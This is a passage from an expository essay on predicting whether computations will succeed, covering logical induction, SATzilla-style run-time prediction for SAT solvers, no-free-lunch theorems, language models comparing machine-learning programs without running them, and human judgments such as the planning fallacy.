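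Each trader is a computer program that receives the day's number, *n*, and produces orders that can depend on all the prices so far. It must do this in *polynomial time*, which means its number of steps can't exceed some fixed polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³ + 5. One simple trader compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation ("it is not the case that it is not the case that..."), then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. The two sentences are logically equivalent, so the trader can profit from any difference in price without risk.

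A trader *exploits* the market if it can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50 before then, which it would have lost if the sentence were false. It then gains 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can also gain from sentences that nobody has proved. If "solver A will finish" is priced at 20 cents and "solver B will finish" at 30 cents, the trader can buy ten shares of each for $5. If someone then proves that at least one of the solvers will finish, the shares are together worth at least $10, even if nobody knows which solver it will be. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values consistent with the proofs so far. The trader exploits the market if the lowest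 of these values never falls below some fixed level while the highest rises without limit.

A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader can exploit its prices. This is a weaker version of the old betting argument. Someone who has calculated a digit of pi can still win a few dollars from the reasoner, but no efficient method of betting can keep winning forever at limited risk.

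### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

It isn't obvious that such prices exist, because a sentence's truth can depend on its own price. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. Like the program *D*, this sentence turns out the opposite of what is predicted, so buyers profit if the price is below 50 cents and sellers profit if it is 50 cents or more.

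Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, which in effect limits how precisely traders can distinguish prices. If a trader buys heavily at 49.9 cents and sells heavily at 50, its orders must pass through every size in between, so at some price between the two it neither buys nor sells.

Suppose a trader orders 10 × (0.3 − *price*) shares of a sentence, where a negative number means a sale. This order is zero at 30 cents, so a market with no other traders could use that price. If a second trader orders 10 × (0.6 − *price*) shares, the combined order is zero at 45 cents, where the first trader sells 1.5 shares and the second buys them. The trader who turns out to be right gains exactly what the other loses, so the reasoner loses nothing.

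The full algorithm does this for every polynomial-time trader. It lists the traders and combines their orders into those of a single firm, adding more traders each day. Each trader has a budget, and the firm scales back any orders that could lose more than the trader's budget. It also gives less weight to traders further down the list, so that the firm's total possible loss is finite.

On day *n*, the algorithm searches for prices at which the firm's new orders could gain no more than 1/2^*n* dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. These limits add up to $1, so the firm can never gain more than $1 in total. If any trader could make unlimited gains at limited risk, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of them, and its gains would be unlimited too. So no trader on the list can exploit the market. The algorithm uses no randomness and needs no information beyond the proofs.

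### Predicting programs that nobody has run

Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every number it is given, but there is no general proof of this. The only way to prove it for a particular input is to run the program, and the running time grows so fast that input 50 would take a million days. The sentence "on input 50, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is still quick to write down.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's probability for the *n*th such sentence on day *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows. If the price fell below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could make unlimited profits while never having more than about a dollar at risk. It would wait until one of these sentences cost less than 95 cents, buy a share, hold it until the proof appeared, gain at least 5 cents and start again. The price can therefore fall below 95 cents only finitely many times, and the same is true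 of any other threshold below $1.

They compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced results by intuition, and G. H. Hardy, who checked them. After Hardy had verified enough of Ramanujan's claims, he had good reason to trust new ones long before he could prove them.

The same theorem covers whether programs halt. If an efficient method generates an endless series of programs that all halt, the probability the inductor assigns on day *n* to the *n*th program halting approaches 1 as *n* grows, however long the programs run. This doesn't contradict the undecidability of halting, because the inductor may be wrong about any finite number of programs in the series, and the theorem doesn't cover programs that fit no such pattern.

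The result is weaker for programs that run forever, because there may be no proof that they never halt. The inductor learns only not to expect them to halt within a very long time. That is enough for an agent with a deadline, which only needs to know whether the solver will finish in twenty minutes.

A stronger result would conflict with the method's other properties. In 1964 Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who sees more and more examples of a true general claim, such as "this program is still running after *x* steps, for every *x*", should approach certainty that it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can always do this and also have logically consistent probabilities in the limit.

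### When there is no pattern to find

Many series of computations have no pattern simple enough to predict each result. Garrabrant and colleagues consider digits of pi at positions that grow extremely fast. If no efficient method can pick out positions where a 7 is more or less common than usual, the inductor's probability for a 7 approaches 10%. When the inductor eventually has the resources to calculate a particular digit, its probability that the digit is a 7 moves to 0 or 1.

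The theorem also allows the right probability to vary from case to case. Suppose that, in an endless series of ever larger SAT puzzles, March_dl04 solves 85% of the random ones and 42% of the industrial ones. If the type is easy to recognise and no other efficient test helps to predict the result, a logical inductor's probabilities will approach 0.85 for random puzzles and 0.42 for industrial ones. If there were another such test, even one that nobody had thought of, some trader on the list would be using it, and the probabilities would eventually reflect it.

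The probabilities also become consistent with the logical relationships between sentences over time. If one can prove that exactly one of three solvers will solve each puzzle in a series, their probabilities of success approach a sum of 1, even while it remains unclear which solver will succeed. Otherwise, a trader could make a guaranteed profit by buying or selling all three shares together.

Calibration is more complicated. If the share of true sentences among those priced close to 80 cents when the inductor had to predict them settles down as the list grows, it settles at 80%. But it may never settle, even when every estimate is reasonable. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, sentences come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each batch is assigned a distant digit of pi, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner that can't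 calculate the digits in time should give each sentence a probability of 0.5. The table shows the results if the first five of these digits alternate between even and odd.

| Batch | Sentences in batch | Outcome | Share of all sentences so far that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | false | 9% |
| 3 | 100 | true | 91% |
| 4 | 1,000 | false | 9% |
| 5 | 10,000 | true | 91% |

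Anyone who checked the reasoner's record at the end of a batch would conclude that its estimates of 0.5 were badly calibrated. The same could happen to an agent that uses one solver on thousands of similar puzzles, if a single undiscovered fact about the solver decides how well it does on all of them, because the thousands of results would then contain little more information than one.

Quick feedback removes this problem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's average error approaches zero on any series of predictions where an efficient program can work out each result before the next prediction is due. This condition fits an agent that sees how each run ends before estimating the next, but not one that has to estimate a whole batch in advance.

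### How long the agent would have to wait

All these theorems describe what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues say an inductor learns a pattern "in a timely manner" if its probability for the *n*th sentence is close to the right value on day *n*, for every *n* after some starting point. They place no limit on how late that starting point may be.

The definition of a logical inductor doesn't constrain its prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if someone changes an inductor's prices on a finite number of days, it is still an inductor. Their example sets every price to 0 on the 23rd day, but the result would also hold if every price were 0 for the first billion days. An agent with one puzzle and twenty minutes therefore can't infer anything about how good an estimate is from knowing that a logical inductor produced it.

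It is also impossible to calculate, for every sentence, how long its price will take to settle. The price approaches 1 if the sentence has a proof, and a limit below 1 if it doesn't. If a program could always calculate how many days a price needs to come within any chosen distance of its limit, an agent could take the sentence "a given program halts" and search for a proof while calculating the limit more and more precisely. It would eventually either find a proof or see that the limit was below 1. As long as the axioms prove nothing false, this would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Bounds may exist for narrower classes of sentences, but Garrabrant and colleagues describe the ones they have as poor.

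The algorithm is also far too slow to run on real problems, because it has to search through possible prices for a growing number of sentences until it finds a set that works against a growing number of traders. Allowing only faster traders, such as those that need at most about *n*² steps, would speed it up, but it would then miss patterns that take longer to detect. It also doesn't focus on the sentences an agent needs for a decision, which matters when time or computation is limited. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account".

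Logical induction gives a better answer to the objection that 0.85 is an irrational estimate for a result that logic already fixes. Hacking could say that such an estimate was permissible, but logical induction gives a reason to prefer it to 0.97 when 85% of similar runs succeed and no efficient test can separate the successes from the failures. An agent that kept estimating 0.97 in that case would keep losing money to a simple betting program.

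### Other approaches and later work

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, also combines probability with the theory of algorithms to build a different model of fair bets on unproved mathematical statements. He connects it to the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous" proofs. Zeilberger imagined a future in which full proofs had become too expensive, so mathematicians would publish a result with the probability that it was true and the price of making sure. MacFie argues that such probabilities would be partly subjective, so two competent agents could give different estimates for the same untried computation without either having made a mistake.

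Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that for every computable method of prediction there is a computable sequence that it fails to learn. The proof builds a sequence that contradicts the method's predictions. A logical inductor can learn every pattern that its traders can detect, but only because it takes much longer to run than they do. None of them is fast enough to compute a sequence built to contradict it. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) continues this work on the limits of computable inductive logics.

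*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) applies the idea of logical uncertainty to the estimates of an AI system that approximates the probability an exact calculation from its data would give. A statement such as "the exact probability is between 0.6 and 0.8" is already true or false, and enough computation would show which. Until then, the system can only give the statement a probability, which reflects what the paper calls "computational uncertainty".

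Suppose the system's estimate has a more than 99% chance of being within 0.05 of the exact value. If the estimate is 0.70, the exact value is very likely between 0.65 and 0.75, so an agent offered the earlier contract, which is worth accepting above 0.5, can accept it without calculating further. If the estimate is 0.52, the exact value could easily be below 0.5. More computation can reduce the margin of error. But the agent has to know roughly how large the margin is to reason this way, and the theorems about logical inductors don't provide that number for a single puzzle with a deadline.

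## Predicting success from features of the problem and the method

If an agent can't work out beforehand whether a solver will finish, it can still look at how the solver did on similar problems. John Rice (not the Rice of Rice's theorem) described this approach in general terms in 1976 as the *algorithm selection problem*. He assumed a collection of possible problems, a set of methods and a measure of how well each method performs on each problem. The agent doesn't know the performance in advance, but it can compute *features* of a problem, which are numbers that describe it, such as the length of a formula. It must find a good rule for using these features to choose a method.

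Let *f*(*x*) be the features of problem *x*, and *m*(*a*, *x*) the performance of method *a* on that problem. The best rule *S* for choosing a method from these features maximizes the average of *m*(*S*(*f*(*x*)), *x*) over the problems the agent will face.

By the earlier SATzilla percentages, an agent facing equal numbers of random and industrial puzzles would solve 63.5% of them by always running March_dl04 and 62% by always running Eureka. If the puzzle's type is the only feature, the best rule is to run March_dl04 on random puzzles and Eureka on industrial ones, which solves 84.5%. A perfect rule would solve them all, because Xu and colleagues left out the puzzles that none of their seven solvers could solve. But a rule based on type alone has to pick the same solver for every random puzzle, so doing better requires features that vary between puzzles of the same type.

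### Building a run-time predictor

One way to choose is to predict how long each solver will take and run the fastest. Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, compared several ways of making these predictions. They used 11 solvers for three kinds of problem: SAT, finding the shortest route through a set of places, and mixed integer programming, where some of the unknown quantities must be whole numbers. The procedure is the same for all three:

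1. Collect many problems like the ones the agent expects to face.
2. Compute the same features for each problem.
3. Run the solver on each problem and record how long it takes.
4. Fit a model that predicts the logarithm of the run time from the features.
5. For a new problem, compute the features and put them into the model.

Hutter and colleagues used 138 features for SAT. The simplest are the number of variables and the number of clauses, which are the separate conditions that a solution has to meet. Others describe how the variables and clauses are connected. A third group comes from running a solver on the puzzle for about two seconds and recording, for example, how quickly it makes progress. An estimate that uses these last features isn't strictly made in advance if the agent is considering the same solver. But the agent is often considering a different one, and short runs of one type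 of solver can help predict the run time of another.

The logarithm matters because run times vary so much. Without it, predicting 101 seconds for a 1-second run would count as the same error as predicting 3,100 seconds for a 3,000-second run. On a logarithmic scale, the error depends on the ratio of predicted to actual time, which is about 100 for the first prediction and about 1.03 for the second.

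The simplest models add up the features, each multiplied by a weight. An invented example for a puzzle with *v* variables is

log₁₀(*time in seconds*) = 0.01*v* − 1,

which predicts 10 seconds for 200 variables and 100 seconds for 300. *Ridge regression* chooses the weights that give the smallest squared errors on the training problems, with a penalty for large weights. The version in SATzilla also includes products of pairs of features, and keeps only the features and products that most improve its predictions.

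A *regression tree* instead divides the training puzzles into groups by a series of tests, such as whether a puzzle has more than 500 variables. Its prediction for a new puzzle is the average logarithm of the run times in that puzzle's group. A *random forest* averages the predictions of many trees, each built with some random choices so that the trees differ. The more their predictions for a puzzle differ, the more uncertain the forest's prediction is.

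### From run times to probabilities

Hutter and colleagues stopped any run that lasted an hour. They tested each model on problems held back from training, and measured its typical error as the root-mean-square error in log₁₀ run time. An error of 0.47 on this scale means the prediction was off by a factor of 10^0.47, or about 3. The table converts some of their results into these factors.

| Solver | Problems | Ridge regression | Random forest |
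|---|---|---|---|
| Minisat 2.0 | SAT, software verification | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Minisat 2.0 | SAT, competition puzzles of all types | 10 | 3.0 |
| CryptoMinisat | SAT, industrial | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| tnm | SAT, random, with a solution | 10 | 7.6 |
| Gurobi | Mixed integer programming, varied | 32 | 15 |
| Concorde | Shortest routes, random places | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Minisat's run times on the competition puzzles varied by a factor of almost a million, so a typical error of a factor of 3 is small by comparison. Random forests did best on every set of SAT puzzles and on the most varied sets of the other problems. Ridge regression did about as well on some sets of very similar problems.

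An agent with a deadline needs a probability of success, and it can get one from a predicted run time and the typical error. If the errors follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, the probability of finishing in time is

*p* = Φ((*L* − *μ*)/*σ*),

where *L* is the logarithm of the time limit, *μ* is the predicted logarithm of the run time, *σ* is the typical error on the same scale, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The next table applies this to a twenty-minute limit, with the typical errors for Minisat on the competition puzzles.

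| Predicted run time | Probability of finishing, random forest | Probability of finishing, ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 400 seconds | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 1,200 seconds | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3,600 seconds | 0.16 | 0.32 |

For the same predicted time, the less accurate model gives probabilities closer to 0.5. Both models' probabilities could be well calibrated, but the forest's would usually separate successes from failures better. The formula would underestimate the chance of long runs if the run times had heavy tails.

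### Choosing a solver with SATzilla

Xu and colleagues built SATzilla by running seven solvers on 4,811 puzzles from earlier competitions, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per run. They used 40% of the puzzles that at least one solver could solve to train the models, 30% to make design choices and 30% for the final test. The version for mixed puzzles works as follows:

1. It runs March_dl04 for five seconds, then another solver, SAPS, for two seconds.
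2. If neither has solved the puzzle, it spends up to a minute computing 48 features.
3. It predicts the run time of each of five solvers and runs the one with the shortest.
4. If it can't compute the features in time, it runs Eureka.

They chose the five solvers by testing every subset of the seven. The best subset left out Rsat, which solved 70% of the puzzles on its own, but included Kcnfs06, which solved only 50%. Kcnfs06 was very good at random puzzles and poor at industrial ones, whereas Rsat's results were close to those of Minisat, which was already in the set. A selector gains most from solvers that succeed where the others fail. Adding a solver can also make a selector worse, because the selector might badly underestimate the new solver's run time and choose it for a puzzle that another solver would have finished.

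On mixed puzzles, SATzilla took 159 seconds on average, compared with 389 for March_dl04, the best single solver. These averages count each unfinished run as 1,200 seconds and include the time SATzilla took to compute features. Different versions of SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT competition, which had more than 30 entrants.

These versions used ridge regression, whose predictions were often wrong by a factor of about ten. But a selector only has to rank the solvers correctly. If it predicts 200 seconds for March_dl04 and 2,000 for Eureka, and the true times are 20 and 200, it still correctly chooses March_dl04. Choosing the slower solver also wastes little time when both would take about equally long. An agent deciding whether to attempt the puzzle needs more accurate predictions, because its decision depends on the actual chance of success.

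SATzilla also estimates whether a puzzle has a solution, since this affects how long a solver takes. Its estimates were right for 94% of random puzzles and 92% of industrial ones, but only 70% of handmade ones. Xu and colleagues define the probability that a puzzle has a solution as the share of puzzles with matching features that have one. This is a practical way for an agent to quantify its logical uncertainty, although the number depends on which features it uses.

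A later version had more solvers, more training puzzles, and better methods for choosing a solver. The table shows how much each change helped on handmade puzzles.

| Solver or selector | Handmade puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| March_dl04, the best single solver | 72.4% |
| Original SATzilla | 80.4% |
| With more solvers and training puzzles | 87.4% |
| With improved methods as well | 95.6% |

The percentages again exclude puzzles that none of the solvers could finish, which made up about 28% of the full collection. An agent that doesn't know whether its puzzle is one of these should use a lower estimate. In the first set of experiments, for example, March_dl04 solved 73% of the puzzles that at least one of the seven solvers could finish. Those puzzles made up about 68% of the whole collection, so March_dl04 solved about half of the whole collection.

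Newer solvers have since replaced most of those in these experiments. According to Hutter and colleagues, SATzilla improved after 2009 when it switched to random forests. Some later selectors predict which solver in each pair will do better, rather than predicting run times, and then run the solver that wins most of these comparisons. In training, they give more weight to puzzles where the two run times are far apart, because a wrong choice wastes the most time on those puzzles.

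### The cost of making the prediction

A selector that used every solver's run time as a feature would always choose correctly, but it would have to run all the solvers first.

Computing a problem's features can take longer than solving it. Minisat solved a set of software-verification puzzles in 0.89 seconds on average and 5.32 seconds at most. Hutter and colleagues needed an average of 4.9 seconds to compute the features that are quickest to compute for these puzzles, and 59 seconds to compute all of them. An agent with such a puzzle should run Minisat without computing the features first.

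Features are more useful when solving takes longer. Minisat took 1,146 seconds on average on industrial puzzles, counting unfinished runs as an hour. The table shows how the random forest's predictions improved as it used features that take longer to compute.

| Features used | Average time to compute | Typical error (factor) |
|---|---|---|
| Size only | almost none | 8.7 |
| Cheap features as well | 24 seconds | 3.7 |
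| Moderately expensive features as well | 85 seconds | 3.5 |
| All features | 231 seconds | 3.3 |

An agent with twenty minutes should probably compute only the features that are quick to compute. Computing the rest would take almost a fifth of its time and improve the prediction only slightly.

SATzilla starts with two short solver runs, so it doesn't have to compute features for easy puzzles. On the mixed set, March_dl04 solved 43.4% of the puzzles within five seconds, and SAPS solved 14.5% of the others in the next two seconds. SATzilla therefore needed features for only about half the puzzles. For 19% of the industrial puzzles, however, computing the features took longer than the one-minute limit, so SATzilla used its fallback solver, Eureka.

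Building the predictor also takes time. At the average run times that Xu and colleagues report, running all seven solvers on all 4,811 puzzles would take roughly 290 days of processor time. SATzilla saves 230 seconds per puzzle compared with March_dl04, so it would have to solve about another 110,000 puzzles to save that much time. This estimate is somewhat too high, since some of the runs were for testing, and finding the best single solver also takes many runs. But someone with only a few puzzles to solve would do better to use an existing predictor. Features that take a long time to compute can still save time overall if the same puzzles come up repeatedly, as they do when someone is tuning a solver's settings.

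### Runs that stopped before finishing

Training data usually includes runs that hit the time limit. The record then shows only that the solver needed more than, say, 1,200 seconds.

How a model treats runs that were stopped before they finished can change its predictions a lot. Suppose a solver attempts three puzzles with the same features. It takes 10 seconds on the first and 100 on the second, and is still running on the third when someone stops it after 1,200 seconds. If the third run would have taken 100,000 seconds, the average on a logarithmic scale is about 460 seconds. Leaving out that run lowers the average to 32 seconds, and counting it as 1,200 seconds lowers it to 106, so both methods make the solver look faster than it is.

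SATzilla handles runs that were cut off at the time limit with a method that Josef Schmee and Gerald Hahn published in 1979. It first fits a model as if these runs had finished at the limit. It then uses the model to estimate how long each run would have taken, given that it lasted longer than the limit, and refits the model with these estimates. It repeats the estimating and refitting until the estimates settle.

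For example, if the model predicts 1,000 seconds for an unfinished run, with a typical error of 0.5 on the log₁₀ scale, the method replaces 1,200 seconds with about 2,800. Xu and colleagues found this significantly better than either shortcut. However, the method assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, and nobody has observed how long the stopped runs would have taken.

Hutter and colleagues counted unfinished runs as one hour in their main comparison, and found that a better way of handling them made their random forests more accurate. Counting unfinished runs as one hour can also make a model look more accurate in tests than it is. If a solver fails on most problems, a model can get a small average error by predicting about an hour for nearly all of them, although the true run times might be anywhere from two hours to several years.

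The agent can avoid the difficulty if its deadline matches the time limit on the training runs. It then only needs to predict whether a run will finish in time, which is recorded for every training run. The later version of SATzilla similarly predicts each solver's score under the competition's rules, which give zero to a run that doesn't finish. But an agent with an hour can't learn from runs limited to twenty minutes how many of the unfinished ones would have succeeded in the next forty.

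### Unfamiliar problems and the no-free-lunch theorems

A model's predictions can be badly wrong for problems unlike those in its training data. The invented formula above is reasonable for puzzles with 200 or 300 variables, but for 2,000 variables it predicts 10^19 seconds, which is longer than the age of the universe. Real models have also failed this way. On a varied set of mixed integer problems, a few extreme predictions raised ridge regression's typical error to 270 million powers of ten.

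Random forests can't make this kind of mistake, because each tree predicts an average of run times from its training data. For the same reason, they can't predict a run time longer than any in that data. The uncertainty estimates from Hutter and colleagues' forests do provide some warning, since they grow as a problem gets further from the training problems.

Success is much easier to predict on new problems of a familiar kind. Xu and colleagues trained a version of SATzilla on industrial puzzles from before 2007 and tested it on industrial puzzles from the 2007 competition. It solved 87% of them, while the best medal-winning solver solved 82%. They ran this test themselves after the competition, with a shorter time limit than the official one.

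Logic does not guarantee that results on past puzzles predict results on new ones. Suppose an agent has four puzzles and its solver will either finish or fail each one, which gives 16 possible patterns of results. If the solver finishes the first three, two patterns remain, one in which it finishes the fourth and one in which it fails. If all 16 patterns were equally likely to begin with, the chance of success on the fourth puzzle is still 0.5. This holds whatever happened on the first three, so an agent that expects the past to continue does no better on average than one that expects the opposite.

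This is a small case of the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert proved for learning from examples in 1996 and, with William Macready, for search and optimisation in 1997. The first is that all learning methods have the same average accuracy on cases outside the training data if every possible relationship between features and results is equally likely. The second is that any two search methods that never check the same candidate twice perform equally well on average over all possible problems of a given size. A method that does better than another on some problems must therefore do worse on others.

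The usual reply is that real problems aren't a uniform sample of all possible ones. If every pattern of results were equally likely, a solver's successes would look like coin tosses. It would almost certainly solve between 45% and 55% of any thousand puzzles, and its results would be unrelated to any feature of them. March_dl04's success rates on random and industrial puzzles would be practically impossible under that assumption. There is also a good reason for the regularity, since industrial puzzles often describe circuits or programs people designed, and these have structure that a solver can use.

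The reply doesn't refute the theorems. Someone who believed that all patterns were equally likely would treat March_dl04's record as a coincidence and still expect 0.5 for the next puzzle. Any prediction from past cases has to assume some regularity that the data alone can't prove. A predictor's accuracy therefore depends on both the predictor and the set of problems, so the agent can't use a typical error of a factor of 3 on competition puzzles to estimate the predictor's error on puzzles from somewhere else.

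### Predicting which machine-learning program will score higher

SATzilla needs a long record of runs by the same few solvers, which an agent that writes a new program for each task doesn't have. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could compare new programs just by reading them.

They collected 895 machine-learning programs that two automated systems, AIDE and AutoMind, had written for 26 competition tasks, such as classifying images or text. Running one of these programs can take up to nine hours. They paired programs written for the same task and left out pairs with no clear winner, which gave 18,438 pairs. The language model received the task description, both programs and a short report on the data. It had to predict which program would score higher and state its confidence.

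| Method of prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 50.0% |
| Choosing the more complex program | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 61.5% |
| Running both programs and comparing their scores on held-back training data | 72.2% |

The last row shows that even running the programs doesn't reliably predict their results on the competition's hidden test data, because a program can do well on the data available during development and then worse on the hidden data. DeepSeek's predictions improved on guessing by about half as much as running the programs did, and took seconds instead of hours. Predictions made without running anything could exceed 72.2%, though Zheng and colleagues regard that figure as a ceiling. A good reader of code might notice that a program is likely to fit the development data too closely, which its score on that data could hide.

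The large number of pairs makes the result look more certain than it is. Each program appears in about 41 pairs on average, so one misjudged program can cause many errors. Zheng and colleagues give a margin of ±0.2 points for DeepSeek's accuracy, but this only measures how much the result varied when they repeated the test on the same pairs. Because the test used only 26 tasks, accuracy on a new set of tasks could differ by much more. Accuracy also varied between fields, from 57.4% on data-science tasks to 66.9% on language tasks.

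Zheng and colleagues also tested which information improved the predictions. DeepSeek was right 56.7% of the time with only the task description and the code. Adding statistics about the data raised this to 59.0%, and a report that explained in words what the statistics meant raised it to 61.3%. With a report about the wrong data, accuracy was 56.8%, so the benefit came from the report's content and not just from the extra text. In a separate test on 2,292 of the pairs, the model's accuracy fell from 61.3% to 55.9% when it had to answer without reasoning first.

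Larger models weren't much more accurate. In the Qwen family, accuracy levelled off at about 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and stayed about the same up to about a trillion.

An agent often has more than two options, so Zheng and colleagues also had DeepSeek rank up to five programs.

| Programs to rank | Best program ranked first | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
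| 2 | 61.3% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 43.4% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 31.1% | 20.0% |

They take the fall in accuracy from 61.3% with two programs to 31.1% with five as a sign that the model can't judge consistently among more than two. But random guessing also gets worse, falling from 50% to 20%. Compared with guessing, the model did better as the list grew, from 1.2 times the chance rate with two programs to nearly 1.6 times with five. The correlation between its rankings and the true ones stayed between 0.22 and 0.25 at every list length. The simpler explanation is that the model is weak at telling programs apart, however many there are. An agent that always uses the model's first choice from five will miss the best program more than two-thirds of the time.

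There is little evidence on how people would compare with the models. Zheng and colleagues describe one case in which people preferred a complex neural network and the model correctly preferred a simpler program because the data set was small. One case can't show that models generally judge better than experts. The models may also have had an advantage because, although the programs were new, the competitions were public and people may have discussed online which methods worked.

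A weak predictor can still be useful if the agent tests what the predictor picks. Zheng and colleagues built ForeAgent, a system based on AIDE. To improve a program, ForeAgent writes ten new versions, uses DeepSeek to compare them and runs only the most promising one. It acts on a comparison only if DeepSeek's stated confidence is at least 0.7, which makes sense because DeepSeek tended to be right more often when it was more confident.

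ForeAgent and AIDE each attempted five scientific tasks, with twelve hours per run. ForeAgent reached its best performance in about a sixth of the time on average and considered 3.2 times as many programs. Its final programs also beat a larger share of the human contestants, by 6% on average.

Such modest accuracy is enough because a comparison takes only seconds and a bad one wastes at most a single run, whose result then shows that the program was poor. An agent that had to submit the chosen program without running it would not have this protection from the model's mistakes. Choosing one of the ten versions at random would be no better than writing only one, so the predictions probably account for much of the gain. However, the gain was measured on only five tasks, with three runs each, and three of those tasks were also among the 26 in the main experiment.

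## How accurately people and language models judge their own chances

An agent without a long record of runs to learn from can still judge whether it is likely to solve a problem. It may base that judgment on knowledge of its own abilities that an outside observer lacks, or only on how hard the problem looks, which an observer could see too. Experiments on people and language models have tested how accurate these judgments are.

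### People's first impressions of a problem

In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) compared algebra problems with insight problems, which people usually solve by suddenly seeing them in a new way. In a classic example, water lilies double in area every day and cover a whole lake on day 60. Many people start calculating when asked on which day the lilies cover half the lake, but the answer is day 59.

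Before starting work, participants judged how likely they were to solve each problem. These judgments predicted success on the algebra problems but not on the insight problems. Participants were also much too optimistic, especially about the insight problems. How often people in general solved a problem predicted a particular person's success better than that person's own judgment did.

While they worked, participants repeatedly rated how close they felt to a solution. These "warmth" ratings rose gradually on algebra problems but tended to stay low on insight problems until just before the answer came. Someone who gave up whenever they felt no closer would therefore abandon some insight problems shortly before they would have solved them.

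The warmth pattern did not appear in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016), in which 51 people watched 32 short videos of magic tricks and tried to work out how each was done. Warmth ratings did not differ between the solutions that people said had come to them by insight and their other solutions. The insight solutions were more often correct, and people were more confident in them, but confidence was a weaker guide to whether they were correct. The people in this experiment classified their own solutions afterwards, whereas Metcalfe and Wiebe classified the problems in advance.

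Tirza Lauterman and Rakefet Ackerman studied an even earlier judgment, the first impression of whether a problem has a solution. They used visual puzzles in which people have to find the rule behind a grid of shapes, and made some unsolvable by rearranging the shapes so that no rule fitted. People had a few seconds to judge whether each puzzle was solvable, and later tried to solve it without a time limit. Their first impressions predicted how long they worked on a puzzle and how confident they were at the end. But these impressions depended partly on how hard the original puzzle had been, which had no effect on whether the altered version could be solved. An inaccurate first impression can therefore still influence how much effort someone puts in.

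### The planning fallacy

People also tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know how long similar tasks took. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the *planning fallacy* in 1979.

In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to need 34 days and took 55. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. Even their estimates of how long they would need if everything went as badly as it could averaged only 49 days.

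Buehler and his colleagues argued that people making such predictions imagine the steps of the present task and pay little attention to their past delays. In a later experiment, asking people to remember earlier tasks didn't help by itself, but the bias disappeared on average when they also had to describe how their past experience might apply to the task they were about to do.

An agent that has a deadline and misjudges how long a task will take also misjudges its chance of success. Multiplying every student's estimate by 1.6 would have corrected the average without changing which students appeared most likely to finish on time.

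### Learning which strategy to use

These experiments mostly concern tasks that people do once. People do better when they can use the same few strategies again and again and see how each one turns out. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning*, propose that people learn to predict each strategy's performance from the features of a problem, much as SATzilla does for solvers. If every second of work costs the same amount *k*, a person should choose the strategy *s* with the highest value of

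E[*R* | *s*, *x*] − *k* · E[*T* | *s*, *x*],

where *x* is the problem, E[*R* | *s*, *x*] is the reward that the person expects from using *s* on it, and E[*T* | *s*, *x*] is the time they expect it to take.

Suppose that sorting a list correctly pays 50 cents and each second of work costs 1 cent. Method A takes 15 seconds on a nearly ordered list and 60 seconds on a jumbled one. Method B takes 25 seconds on either. Method A therefore earns 35 cents on a nearly ordered list and loses 10 cents on a jumbled one, while B earns 25 cents on both. If half the lists are of each type, someone who learned only which method is better on average would always use B and earn 25 cents per list. Someone who also considered the type of list would use A on the nearly ordered lists and B on the jumbled ones, and would earn an average of 30 cents per list.

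An experiment tested the proposal with two sorting methods. One moves back and forth along the list swapping neighbouring items, which is fast for short lists that are nearly in order. The other sorts small groups and then merges them, which is better for long, jumbled lists. Participants practised both methods and then chose one for each new list. They quickly learned to match the method to the list.

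Two older theories, SSL and RELACS, hold that people come to prefer strategies that have worked well in the past. Lieder and Griffiths (2015), in *When to use which heuristic*, found that such theories can explain how people adapt when all their problems are of the same type. These theories don't explain how people switch strategies from one problem to the next when the types are mixed, which requires people to use the features of each problem.

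A record of past results doesn't help much with a strategy someone has only just thought of. Mills, Gershman and Tenenbaum (2025), in *Strategy selection in complex tasks through adaptive integration*, propose that people combine what they have learned with limited evaluation on the spot. Players in their video game had to cross a grid of moving coloured tiles while following complicated rules about the order of colours. The game allows a great many strategies, and evaluating one takes effort. Players quickly found simplifying strategies such as "only step on red tiles", and changed them when the game began to favour others. According to Mills and colleagues, this fits their account better than one based on learning alone, although their short published summary doesn't include figures for the difference.

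None of this requires people to have accurate feelings about their own chances. A person can learn that a method is slow on long lists by timing it, just as someone watching them could.

### Language models' estimates on coding tasks

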